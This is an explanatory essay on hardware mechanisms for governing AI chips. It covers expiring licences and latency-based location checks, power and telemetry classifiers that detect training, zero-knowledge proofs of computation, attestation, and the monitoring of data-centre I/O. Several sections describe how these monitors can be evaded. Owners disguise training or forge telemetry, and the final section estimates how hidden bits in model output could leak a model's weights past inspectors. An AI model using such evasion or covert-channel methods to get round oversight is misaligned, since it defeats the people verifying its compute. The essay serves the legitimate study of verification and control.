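A guarantee processor would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties had signed them, such as five governments out of seven. The owner could refuse to install an update, so the chip would also need a licence that expires. Each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use. If the chip's rules were older than that, or the licence had expired, the guarantee processor would stop the chip.

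This lets the authorities shut off a chip remotely by withholding its next licence. It works without an internet connection because a courier could deliver licences to an isolated data centre. With a three-month licence, however, an owner can keep using the chip for up to three months after the authorities decide to stop it. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but make more work for operators. The chip also needs a trustworthy clock. If it measured time by counting its own cycles of operation, the owner could save up permitted time by leaving the chip idle.

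A location check can use the speed of light. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply. The chip's owner can add a delay to make it seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key and using it on a device near the server.

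The FlexHEG memo lists location checks as an optional feature, perhaps using satellite signals. It also argues that rules enforced on the chip could make location tracking and central registers of chips unnecessary. But American legislators have concentrated on location.

### Prototypes, legislation and Nvidia's position in late 2026

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, costing less than $5,000 per unit. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set a target of the end of 2025 for compelling prototypes of the chips. By April 2025, a prototype could measure power use in detail, but Petrie and Aarne still described the full system as a research programme that would cost $10 million to $100 million. They thought deployment could follow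 in two to four years if the parts were easy to fit to existing hardware. If chip makers had to build the system into new designs, it could take 3.7 to 7.9 years for those chips to replace the older ones in advanced AI work.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, has the much narrower aim of stopping smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its central requirement that, within a year of the bill becoming law, exported chips must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion. The definition includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as well as software and hardware, so the government could accept visits by inspectors instead of any change to the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background,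 sensibly criticises the text for not requiring surprise inspections, which would give smugglers less time to hide the fact that chips are missing.

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. The bill was not yet law. It would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In the committee's version, the government would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not become compulsory for about four years.

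Nvidia's position had shifted by then. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

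Nvidia's later actions are stronger evidence than his recollection. Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Eastland reported that a year later Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to adopt the software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits. This suggests that tracking is feasible at least for customers who cooperate, but doesn't show that the software would work against an owner determined to disable it.

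Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act would make a chip block a model from running. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. The bill would bring American law closer to FlexHEG's expiring permits.

### An approved model that someone changes

Checking an approved list identifies the model, checking a licence confirms permission, and checking a limit confirms quantity. None of these checks establishes good behaviour, which matters when someone changes an approved model or the way people use it.

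Suppose a regulator approves an honest version of the invoice model. The company then fine-tunes it on 10 million words, including examples that teach it to approve one supplier's forgeries. A GPU with a permitted list would refuse to run the new version because its weights have changed. It would also refuse to run a version trained to catch more forgeries. The company could instead leave the original file as it is and put the changes in a small second file, which the chip combines with the first when it runs the model. If the list covered only the original file, the chip would not detect the changes.

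The company's licence would remain valid after fine-tuning unless it specified the exact weights. Fine-tuning would also add very little to the computing counted towards a limit, because the computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the original training used 10 trillion words, fine-tuning on 10 million would add only about a millionth to the total.

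FlexHEG could handle this case better. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips refuse to run a large model without a signed receipt showing that it had passed certain tests. The fine-tuned model would need a new receipt, and encryption could prevent anyone from changing the weights without approval. But the receipt would show only that the model had passed those tests, which might not include any forged invoices from that one supplier.

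Suppose the company then connects the model to its e-mail and payment systems without changing the weights. The fingerprint, the licence and the test receipt all remain valid, and each answer takes about as much computing as before. But a wrong answer that previously would only have appeared on a clerk's screen can now result in a payment to a swindler.

The forum's sealed unit, which outputs only text and images, would not prevent this. Language models generally use tools by writing text commands that an ordinary program elsewhere carries out. FlexHEG could encrypt the output so that only approved recipients could read it, but it could not control what they did with it.

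### Who would control the rules

Whoever writes the rules for these chips could use those rules to suppress competitors or political opponents. The forum plan offers little protection against this, because a single company or agency would decide which models everyone may run.

To reduce the danger, Petrie and colleagues would put the mechanism only in powerful data-centre chips, make the design public and prevent it from sending out information without the owner's knowledge. New rules would need signatures from several parties. They also argue that a government could already gain similar control by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and requiring those companies to monitor their customers. They think automatic rules on the chip would intrude less than inspections and extensive reporting.

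When licences expire, requiring several signatures to renew them gives weaker protection than it appears to. If five of seven governments must sign every renewal, no four of them can impose a new rule, but any three can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If only three signatures were required, five governments would have to refuse to stop the chips, but any three could impose rules on the other four.

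The proposers' best safeguard against this is a permanent fallback. Owners could always return their chips to a basic set of rules that limited only how many chips could work together at high speed, so small clusters would keep running whatever the governments did. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that this has drawbacks. A permissive fallback would let owners escape later rules, while a strict one would give them little protection. And if the fallback version had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

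## Whether a chip can tell what a matrix multiplication is for

A limit on training works only if something can tell training from other work, and a list of banned models works only if the chip can tell which model it is running. The respondent in the forum exchange thought that a chip for hire could do neither, because AI uses the same matrix multiplications as everything else. Set out in steps, the argument is:

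1. A chip has access only to operations and numbers.
2. The same operations serve AI and other work.
3. The purpose of a computation is not a function of its operations and numbers.
4. So a chip cannot refuse the harmful computations.

Multiplying the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) by the vector (3, 1) gives (−1, 3), because 0×3 + (−1)×1 = −1 and 1×3 + 0×1 = 3. In a video game, this is a quarter turn anticlockwise, which moves a point three steps right of the centre and one step up to one step left and three up. In a neural network, the same matrix could hold the weights of a layer with inputs 3 and 1 and outputs −1 and 3. The chip does the same arithmetic in both cases, so premise 2 is true of a single multiplication.

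Premise 3 is also true. If purpose were a function of the operations and numbers, two runs with the same operations and numbers would always have the same purpose. Suppose a supplier asks a language model to write an e-mail telling customers about its new bank account. A swindler impersonating the supplier gives the same model the same request, and the model's random choices happen to come out the same way. The chip does identical arithmetic and produces an identical e-mail, even though the supplier wants to be paid and the swindler wants to steal the customers' money.

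The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. The premises imply that if a harmful job and a harmless one look the same to the chip, it must either run both or refuse both, so no chip can run every harmless job and refuse every harmful one. But many of the jobs a regulator wants to stop may look different from the permitted ones, and where they look the same, the chip can still refuse both.

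### Is it AI, which model is it, and is its use harmful?

Asking what a matrix multiplication is for can mean asking whether it belongs to an AI system, which model it belongs to, or whether someone is using that model to do harm. A chip can't determine any of these from a single multiplication, but it can often determine the first two from a whole job.

A game rotates points with small matrices, works out where they fall on the screen and colours the pixels. A language model multiplies by matrices thousands of numbers wide in each layer. A common non-linear step between layers replaces every negative number with zero, so (−1, 3) would become (0, 3). Doing this to a point's coordinates in a game would put the point in the wrong place. The order of the operations and the sizes of the matrices are therefore good evidence of whether a job is AI, even though each multiplication alone is not.

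If the chip can read the weights, it can identify the model by its fingerprint.

Detecting whether a job is AI and which model it uses, even perfectly, is not enough to detect harm. The supplier and the swindler both run AI jobs with the same model, so a chip that could detect only those two things would treat both customers alike.

### What hardware signals reveal

Premise 1 leaves out a lot of evidence. Petrie and Aarne write that a monitoring device might observe the contents of the chip's memory, the instructions sent to the chip, its traffic with other chips, its performance counters and its power use. An observer can also record how long each step takes and how often it repeats.

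Training is easier to recognise than most work. After a network in training produces an output, a backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass that produced the output, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips training a model together also have to share the corrections to its weights, which chips answering separate questions don't need to do. They warn that new methods of training across distant machines may make this difference in traffic less useful for recognising training.

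Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how much an observer can learn from the readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide. They recorded nine of these readings once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Some runs trained a model, some used a model that was already trained, and others did unrelated work such as physics simulation, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories, was right about whether a GPU was training a model 98.2 per cent of the time. When the researchers withheld all the data from one type of GPU, accuracy on that type stayed above 99 per cent.

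Even a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms when few chips are training models. The classifier flagged 98.9 per cent of the training it saw and wrongly flagged about 3.1 per cent of the other work. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 busy GPUs, of which 100 are training a model. At those rates, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 300 of the other 9,900, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. This might be good enough to tell inspectors where to look, but if chips shut themselves down at every alarm, they would interrupt hundreds of lawful jobs. The company could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

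Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after training it on the others. On average it was right about 92 per cent of the time. Against the most difficult disguises, whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several GPUs. All these results assume that the readings are genuine. An owner who controls the software could forge them, so Rahman and Tajdari say this kind of monitoring would need tamper-resistant hardware.

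An inspector can measure the chip's electricity supply instead of relying on the chip's own readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the weights were updated, because memory speed limits that step.

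The study also included another 680 recordings of training in disguise. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four disguises, although it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. It caught only 48 to 88 per cent of the training under the fourth, depending on the model, but an extra rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a user who avoided detection would still train more slowly. The study covered only one chip, and the method requires inspectors to have physical access to the hardware.

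A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be less intrusive. Chips training a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their combined power draw rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting this pattern. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent rate of false alarms. The best disguise in the paper hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but the method still caught 87 per cent of those runs within a day. In small-scale tests on a real GPU, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

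No one has yet confirmed these figures in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues also note that the method detects a rhythm rather than training, so a scientific program with a similar cycle would trigger it. Premise 2 applies here too, because different kinds of work can share a rhythm just as they can use the same multiplication.

Signals can also help to identify a model. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study that identified the type of model in use with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, although its detailed measurements slowed the work by a factor of at least 13. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a network's structure and even its weights from physical emissions. Telling the honest invoice model from the version trained to approve one supplier's forgeries would be much harder, since the two have the same structure and nearly the same weights.

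### Different jobs with the same energy use

Power readings are weaker evidence of how much computing a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

*E* = *rC* + *E*₀

Here *E* is the total energy, *C* is the number of operations, *r* is the average energy per operation and *E*₀ is the energy the machine uses for everything else. The meter measures only *E*, so many combinations of *C*, *r* and *E*₀ fit the same reading.

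The researchers measured *r* on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. It ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. One joule could therefore power anywhere from about 51 billion to about 1.3 trillion operations. An owner who declares a small number of high-energy operations may have run a large number of low-energy ones.

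Kimpson and colleagues calculate that even if the inspector also knows which number format the declared work used, the energy reading could fail to reveal extra work equal to as much as 1.16 times what the chip could do in that format in the same period. This theoretical ceiling can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a format in which the chip calculates faster. The researchers also produced pairs of real runs that used equal energy, although one run in each pair contained hidden work worth up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

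The ceiling falls to 0.059 if the inspector can repeat the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and can rule out the kinds of hidden work that use the least energy. No reliable method for an outsider to observe the clock speed is ready to deploy. These limits apply to total energy, whereas the classifiers rely on how power varies over time. An inspector with a power meter can therefore detect that a chip is training a model more easily than they can check that a training run stayed below a limit.

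### Computation on encrypted data

A customer can also hide the numbers from the chip that processes them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a chip carry out any fixed sequence of additions and multiplications on encrypted data without the key. The chip returns an encrypted result, and the owner of the key decrypts it to get the same answer as if the chip had worked on the original data.

A toy version works on single bits (0 or 1). The owner picks a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds a small even number and a multiple of 101 to it. For example, 1 could become 1 + 4 + 7×101 = 712 or 1 + 2 + 5×101 = 508. To decrypt the result, the owner divides it by 101 and checks the remainder, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0.

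A computer without the secret key, 101, can multiply 712 by 508 to get 361,696. The owner divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 15, which is odd, so the answer is 1, which is correct for 1 × 1. If the computer adds the two numbers instead, it gets 1,220, which leaves a remainder of 8. That is even, so the answer is 0, which is correct because 1 + 1 = 0 in single-bit addition. Anyone could guess a key as small as 101, but real schemes use keys that no known method can find in a reasonable time.

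The example also shows why this kind of computing is slow. The encrypted bits had remainders of 5 and 3, and their product had a remainder of 15. After a few more multiplications, the true remainder would exceed 101 and the owner would get wrong answers. A long computation therefore has to keep refreshing its encrypted values, which takes a lot of extra computation. Encrypted values also take up far more space than the originals. A large language model needs billions of multiplications for every word, so it runs much more slowly on encrypted data, and training one this way would be harder still. For now, this makes homomorphic encryption a poor way to hide a large training run.

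The encrypted data reveals nothing useful about its content to the machine that processes it. The customer adds fresh random numbers with each encryption, so the same bit can have a huge number of encrypted forms, and without the key there is no practical way to tell an encrypted invoice from an encrypted recipe. If the customer also encrypts the model's weights, the fingerprint of those weights will no longer match the one on an approved list.

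A chip that computes on encrypted data still needs instructions for which operations to perform. The order and number of those operations may show that it is running a neural network of a certain size, so encryption does not necessarily hide the fact that a job is AI. But it does hide the network's weights and the customer's request. A cloud company therefore loses even the imperfect evidence of purpose it could get by reading a request, such as one that openly asks for help with a fraud.

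### Refusing everything the customer has not declared

The best reply to the matrix multiplication argument is to concede that a chip cannot infer what a computation is for, and to require customers to show what each job is. The chip can then reject any undeclared job without inferring its purpose. Proof-carrying code works this way, and the forum's sealed GPU is an extreme case because its customers never choose the operations.

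Under the same rule, the chip can refuse an encrypted job unless the customer provides evidence that the job uses an approved program and approved weights. Cryptographic methods can provide this evidence without revealing the private data.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor based on this principle. The monitor also checks whether a job is the declared work, but it raises an alarm instead of blocking the job. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it was idle, processing prompts and generating text with a small language model. The monitor learned the patterns of these three activities, without any examples of model training, and treated everything else as suspicious.

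The monitor nevertheless flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in any of five ways. In a separate test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among declared work, and the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The disguises were not designed to defeat this monitor, so a determined opponent might evade it more often.

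These results are stronger than those of the classifiers against their most difficult disguises. Training can escape a classifier by looking different from the kinds of training the classifier can recognise, but to escape Kimpson's monitor it has to look like one of the few activities on the declared list.

### What refusal by default costs

The short list is also a serious restriction. When the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. The alarms were correct under the monitor's rule, which treats every unlisted program as a violation, but that rule would be intolerable on a chip that people use for many purposes. A climate scientist who changes a simulation 20 times in a day would need 20 approvals, or one approval broad enough to cover all the changes, which would leave more room to hide other work.

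The monitor can flag even ordinary use of an approved model. A language model has to process a prompt before it can answer, but when Kimpson left prompt processing out of the examples, the monitor flagged all of it. In an exploratory test, the monitor used a reference made from a few minutes of work on one day and flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. A company that serves many models to millions of customers would have to declare and record far more activities than Kimpson did, and nobody has measured how well the method would work at that scale.

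The recordings are a weak point because an operator could run a little forbidden training while inspectors are making them. The monitor may then learn to accept such training and later miss it without any sign of failure. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work they know it should flag.

Customers would also lose some privacy. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs no access to a model's weights or data, but it can only identify chips that appear to be training something. To show that a job uses an approved model or permitted training data, the customer has to disclose more information, much of which AI companies regard as trade secrets. FlexHEG's guarantee processor could reduce this loss of privacy by checking the details locally and issuing only a signed certificate that the job complies.

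Governments could limit these drawbacks by requiring refusal by default only in large data centres. Games and most small research projects would be unaffected, and the remaining customers would be companies that can handle the paperwork. The policy is plausible for data centres whose chips run a few known models, but it would be a bad one if applied to all GPUs.

Even a chip that checks the user's declaration, the model's fingerprint and the power draw could not tell a supplier from a swindler when both request emails about bank accounts. Both can truthfully declare that they are using an approved model to write a business email. The fingerprint would be correct and the power draw would look normal, so the chip would run both jobs. It could stop the swindler by refusing all emails about bank accounts, but that would stop the supplier too. A bank could tell the two apart by checking who owns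 the account, but the chip has no way to calculate that.

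## Proving which computation was run

A rule that chips accept only declared jobs works only if someone can check the declarations. Customers who use a model over the internet have a similar problem, because they see the answers but not the chip. *NanoZK* (2026) notes that a company could run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, store the weights less precisely, or return an answer saved from an earlier request. Both problems require checking the computation claim, that a particular computation was run, and this can take much less work than repeating the computation.

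### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, and reports that the product is *C*. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a quick test for such answers in 1977. The checker picks a random column *r* of 0s and 1s and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is the correct product, the two always agree.

For example, let *A* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and let *B* have the rows (4, 1) and (5, 2). The correct product has the rows (8, 2) and (19, 7), but the chip returns *C* with the rows (8, 2) and (19, 6). If *r* is (0, 1), then *Br* is (1, 2) and *A*(*Br*) is (2, 7), while *Cr* is (2, 6), so the checker catches the error. It also catches the error if *r* is (1, 1). If *r* is (1, 0) or (0, 0), the wrong number is multiplied by zero and the error goes undetected, so this wrong answer passes half the time.

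A wrong *C* passes one trial with probability at most 1/2. If *C* is wrong, the table of errors *D* = *AB* − *C* has some nonzero entry *d*. In that entry's row, *Dr* equals *d* times one of the random numbers in *r*, plus contributions from the other columns. Whatever those contributions are, at most one of the two choices for that number, 0 or 1, can make the total zero, as passing requires. A wrong *C* therefore passes *k* independent trials with probability at most 2^−*k*, which is less than one in a million for 20 trials.

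Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. One trial takes about 50 million, so 20 trials take roughly 1/68 as many multiplications as recomputing the product.

The test has three requirements that make it awkward for AI. The chip has to commit to its answer before it receives *r*, since someone who knew in advance that *r* was (1, 0) could cheat by putting anything in the answer's second column. The checker needs to see *A* and *B*, one of which usually contains the company's secret weights. And the arithmetic has to be exact, whereas GPUs normally round their results. Even when the test works, it shows only that the product is right, not what it was used for. The quarter-turn matrix would pass whether it was rotating a point in a video game or serving as a layer of a neural network.

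### Proofs that keep the weights secret

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a hypothetical investigator who prompts a company's model to see whether it produces illegal text. The investigator wants to be sure the answers come from the real model, and the company wants to keep its weights private. A zero-knowledge proof can satisfy both. Most such proofs for language models combine three techniques.

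The first is a commitment. The company converts its weights to whole numbers, so the arithmetic is exact, and publishes a short fingerprint of them. Unlike an ordinary hash, this fingerprint lets the company prove facts about the weights later without revealing them. To find different weights with the same fingerprint, the company would have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time.

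The second technique, sumcheck, handles matrix multiplication. One entry in the correct product above was 1×4 + 3×5 = 19. Write the numbers from *A* as *a*(*k*) = 1 + 2*k*, which is 1 when *k* is 0 and 3 when *k* is 1. Write those from *B* as *b*(*k*) = 4 + *k*. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The company claims that the sum is 19 and sends the formula *g*(*k*) = 4 + 9*k* + 2*k*², which is *a*(*k*) times *b*(*k*).
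2. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 4 + 15 = 19.
3. The checker picks a random value of *k*, say 10.
4. The company answers that *a*(10) = 21 and *b*(10) = 14, and proves that these values match its commitments.
5. The checker confirms that 21 × 14 = 294, which equals *g*(10).

If the company claimed the sum was 20, it would have to send a different formula in the first step. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of *k*. Real systems choose *k* from around 2^254 possibilities, so the false formula would almost certainly fail the last step. Real systems also hide values such as 21 and 14, which would otherwise reveal something about the weights.

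Longer sums need more rounds, but each round halves the number of remaining terms. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices involves 2^36 multiplications, which sumcheck can verify in 36 rounds.

The third technique, a lookup argument, handles the non-linear steps between multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Both parties start with a public table of every correct pair of input and output. The company then proves that each pair it used is in the table, without revealing which ones it used. Suppose the pairs in the table have the code numbers 3, 5 and 7, and the company used 3 twice and 5 once. Then for any number *β*:

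1/(*β*+3) + 1/(*β*+3) + 1/(*β*+5) = 2/(*β*+3) + 1/(*β*+5) + 0/(*β*+7)

The left side lists the pairs the company used, and the right side counts how often it used each pair in the table. If the company had used an invalid pair with the code 4, the left side would include 1/(*β*+4). No set of counts would then make the two sides equal except at a few values of *β*, so testing one random *β* is enough.

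Some non-linear steps have too many possible inputs for one table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each input to an exponential function into five parts and multiplies the exponentials of the parts, since *e*^(*x*+*y*) = *e*^*x* × *e*^*y*. Five tables of 65,536 entries each can then replace one table of 2^80 entries.

The company can calculate each random number by hashing everything it has claimed so far, so the checker does not have to be present to pick it. The company cannot know the number until it has fixed those claims. Anyone can then check the finished proof.

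### What the proofs cost

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compiles published measurements of the resources these systems use. It covers zkLLM, zkLoRA (which its developers now call VeriLoRA), the system described in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues), and a system for auditing trained models described in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| System | What it proved | Hardware | Time to prove |
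|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, by Sun and colleagues | One pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion weights | One Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | About 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion weights | One Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues | Main operations in a 512-token audit, 13 billion weights | One Nvidia A100 (40 GB) | 131 seconds |
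| zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues | One pass of GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | Server without a GPU | 21.8 seconds |

These figures are not directly comparable because the systems have different security levels and represent numbers differently. The fine-tuning proofs took roughly a thousand times as long as the steps themselves. Proving 10,000 of these steps, each using only one training example, would take two to four weeks on one chip. Committing to all the numbers took another 156 to 554 seconds, depending on the model.

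Xia and colleagues got worse results when they ran some of the public code. Proving a fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running the step. They estimate that zkLLM would need about 25 minutes for a model of that size on their equipment, nearly twice the published time for a model with 13 billion weights. In the version of zkLLM's code they tested, they could also change the weights and still get a valid proof, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. This flaw was in the code rather than the mathematics, so people who rely on such a proof also have to trust the program that checks it.

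The company Attestable claims to generate proofs for 53 tokens per second from a model with 31 billion weights on one H100. That would be about 20 times zkLLM's published speed, which works out at about 2.6 tokens per second. Attestable's figure comes from its own blog, and nobody has peer-reviewed it.

Proving takes a lot of computation and memory, partly because many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, while AI chips are designed to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits. The prover also has to account for the weights and every intermediate value in the computation. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocated a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory. The job fits on an 80 GB chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

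Checking a proof takes little computation because the checker never handles most of this data. It receives a few short formulas for each round of sumcheck, plus evidence that a few values match the commitments. Sun and colleagues report proofs smaller than 200 kilobytes that take 1 to 3 seconds to check. Liao and colleagues report 2 to 4 seconds for a fine-tuning step, but Xia and colleagues measured 12 to 47 seconds with the public code.

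The computation in the proof also differs from the one that customers use. Companies normally run their models with rounded arithmetic, but the proof covers a copy that uses whole numbers. The two usually give similar answers, but not always the same one. A company could remove this difference by serving the whole-number version to customers, if its answers were good enough.

### Proving how someone trained a model

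A proof of training shows that a developer produced a model by following a declared procedure. The developer can keep the data and the weights secret but not the procedure, because the program that checks the proof has to contain it, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes.

Because proving every step is slow, some systems prove only a random sample. The developer commits to the state of the model after each step, and the checker then chooses which steps the developer must prove. If a developer faked 1 per cent of 10,000 steps, a sample of 300 would include at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time. If the developer faked only one step, the same sample would include it 3 per cent of the time.

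Liang and colleagues' method proves how well the finished model scores on a test, not how it was trained. The auditor first chooses how to score the model, and the developer commits to its weights. The auditor then reveals the test questions, too late for the developer to adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the model and proves that the score is correct. The computation this takes does not depend on the number of training steps. The score could measure how well the model predicts text or how reliably it refuses dangerous requests.

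The proof covers only those questions. As with FlexHEG's test receipts, the fraudulent invoice model could pass if none of the test invoices came from the favoured supplier.

### Attestation, re-running and fingerprints

The other methods are much cheaper, but each requires people to trust something that a zero-knowledge proof does not.

With attestation, they have to trust the chip. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor and memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. A typical version works like this:

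1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a job starts, the chip calculates hashes of the software it loads. That software can also hash the model's weights.
3. The customer sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number and the hashes with its secret key.
5. The customer checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the approved program and model.

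The random number stops the owner from reusing an old statement. Attestation adds little overhead because the chip signs a short statement instead of proving each multiplication. But it is only as reliable as the manufacturer and the chip's defences, which attackers have sometimes broken. The signature shows what the chip loaded, and people have to trust that the chip ran it correctly.

If customers don't trust the chip, they can have someone else run the job again. In one version, several companies do the same job. If their answers differ, a referee looks for the first step at which they disagree and repeats only that step. Finding that step among 200 multiplications takes about eight comparisons, because each one halves the range left to search. Xia and colleagues note that this works as long as at least one of the companies is honest. But everyone who repeats the work needs the model and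 the input, so the owner has to trust them to keep both secret.

A statistical fingerprint is a compressed record of some of the numbers inside the network. The company sends it with the answer, and a checker recalculates those numbers and accepts the fingerprint if it is close enough. This takes little computation, but the checker has to trust that nobody can cheat within the permitted margin. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods have no formal guarantee against deliberate cheating.

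Xia and colleagues combine these methods in a system where a developer commits to some intermediate results during fine-tuning and trusted hardware later repeats a sample of the work. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent.

### Why the same job gives different results on different GPUs

Two GPUs can run the same job correctly and get different results. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the total. Checking a job by re-running it is therefore harder, and fingerprints need a margin for error.

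Badash and colleagues give an example in half precision, a common 16-bit format. Its largest number is 65,504, and near that value it can represent only multiples of 32. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. But if the computer first adds 1 to −65,504, it has to round the result, −65,503, back to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

The same thing happens inside a matrix multiplication. Badash and colleagues multiplied the row (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by a column containing 1, 0.001, 1 and 0.001. The exact answer is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.0020, but an L40S returned 0 because it lost the small numbers when adding them to the large ones. Errors like this can build up over billions of operations until a model outputs a different word or a training run produces different weights.

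An auditor who finds a mismatch therefore doesn't know whether the company cheated. The company could turn off the features that cause the differences, but this often slows the work considerably. It could also record how the GPU rounded each number, but that takes a lot of storage.

Badash and colleagues instead worked out exactly how several types of Nvidia chip add and round. Their software reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor in every test, including some with 4,096-wide matrices. The auditor has to know which type of GPU did the work and how the company's software ordered and grouped the operations, since both can change the result. The company does not have to change how it runs the model. An ordinary processor is far slower than a GPU, so the method suits spot checks best.

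### Recording everything that enters and leaves

All these methods check a declared job. They do not rule out other jobs running secretly in the same data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes addressing this by recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

A device on every outside connection would hash the data passing through and send the hashes to an inspector, while the company kept the data. Later, the inspector could pick some of the hashes and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would repeat the declared jobs and compare the results. The inspector would not see the data, and the company could not change it without changing its hash.

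The company and the inspector would not have to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters would give each a copy of the signals, so the company could confirm that the inspector received only hashes, and the inspector could confirm that nobody had altered them. The device would also overwrite parts of each message that the company could use to hide information. The replacement values have to be random, and neither party should control them, so each would commit to a number, and the device would combine the two numbers after both parties had revealed them.

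The biggest weakness is that the company could hide messages in the text the model produces. Honest GPUs give slightly different results, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and the company could use these to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 hidden bits. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 million bits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Re-running the computation exactly would greatly reduce this leak.

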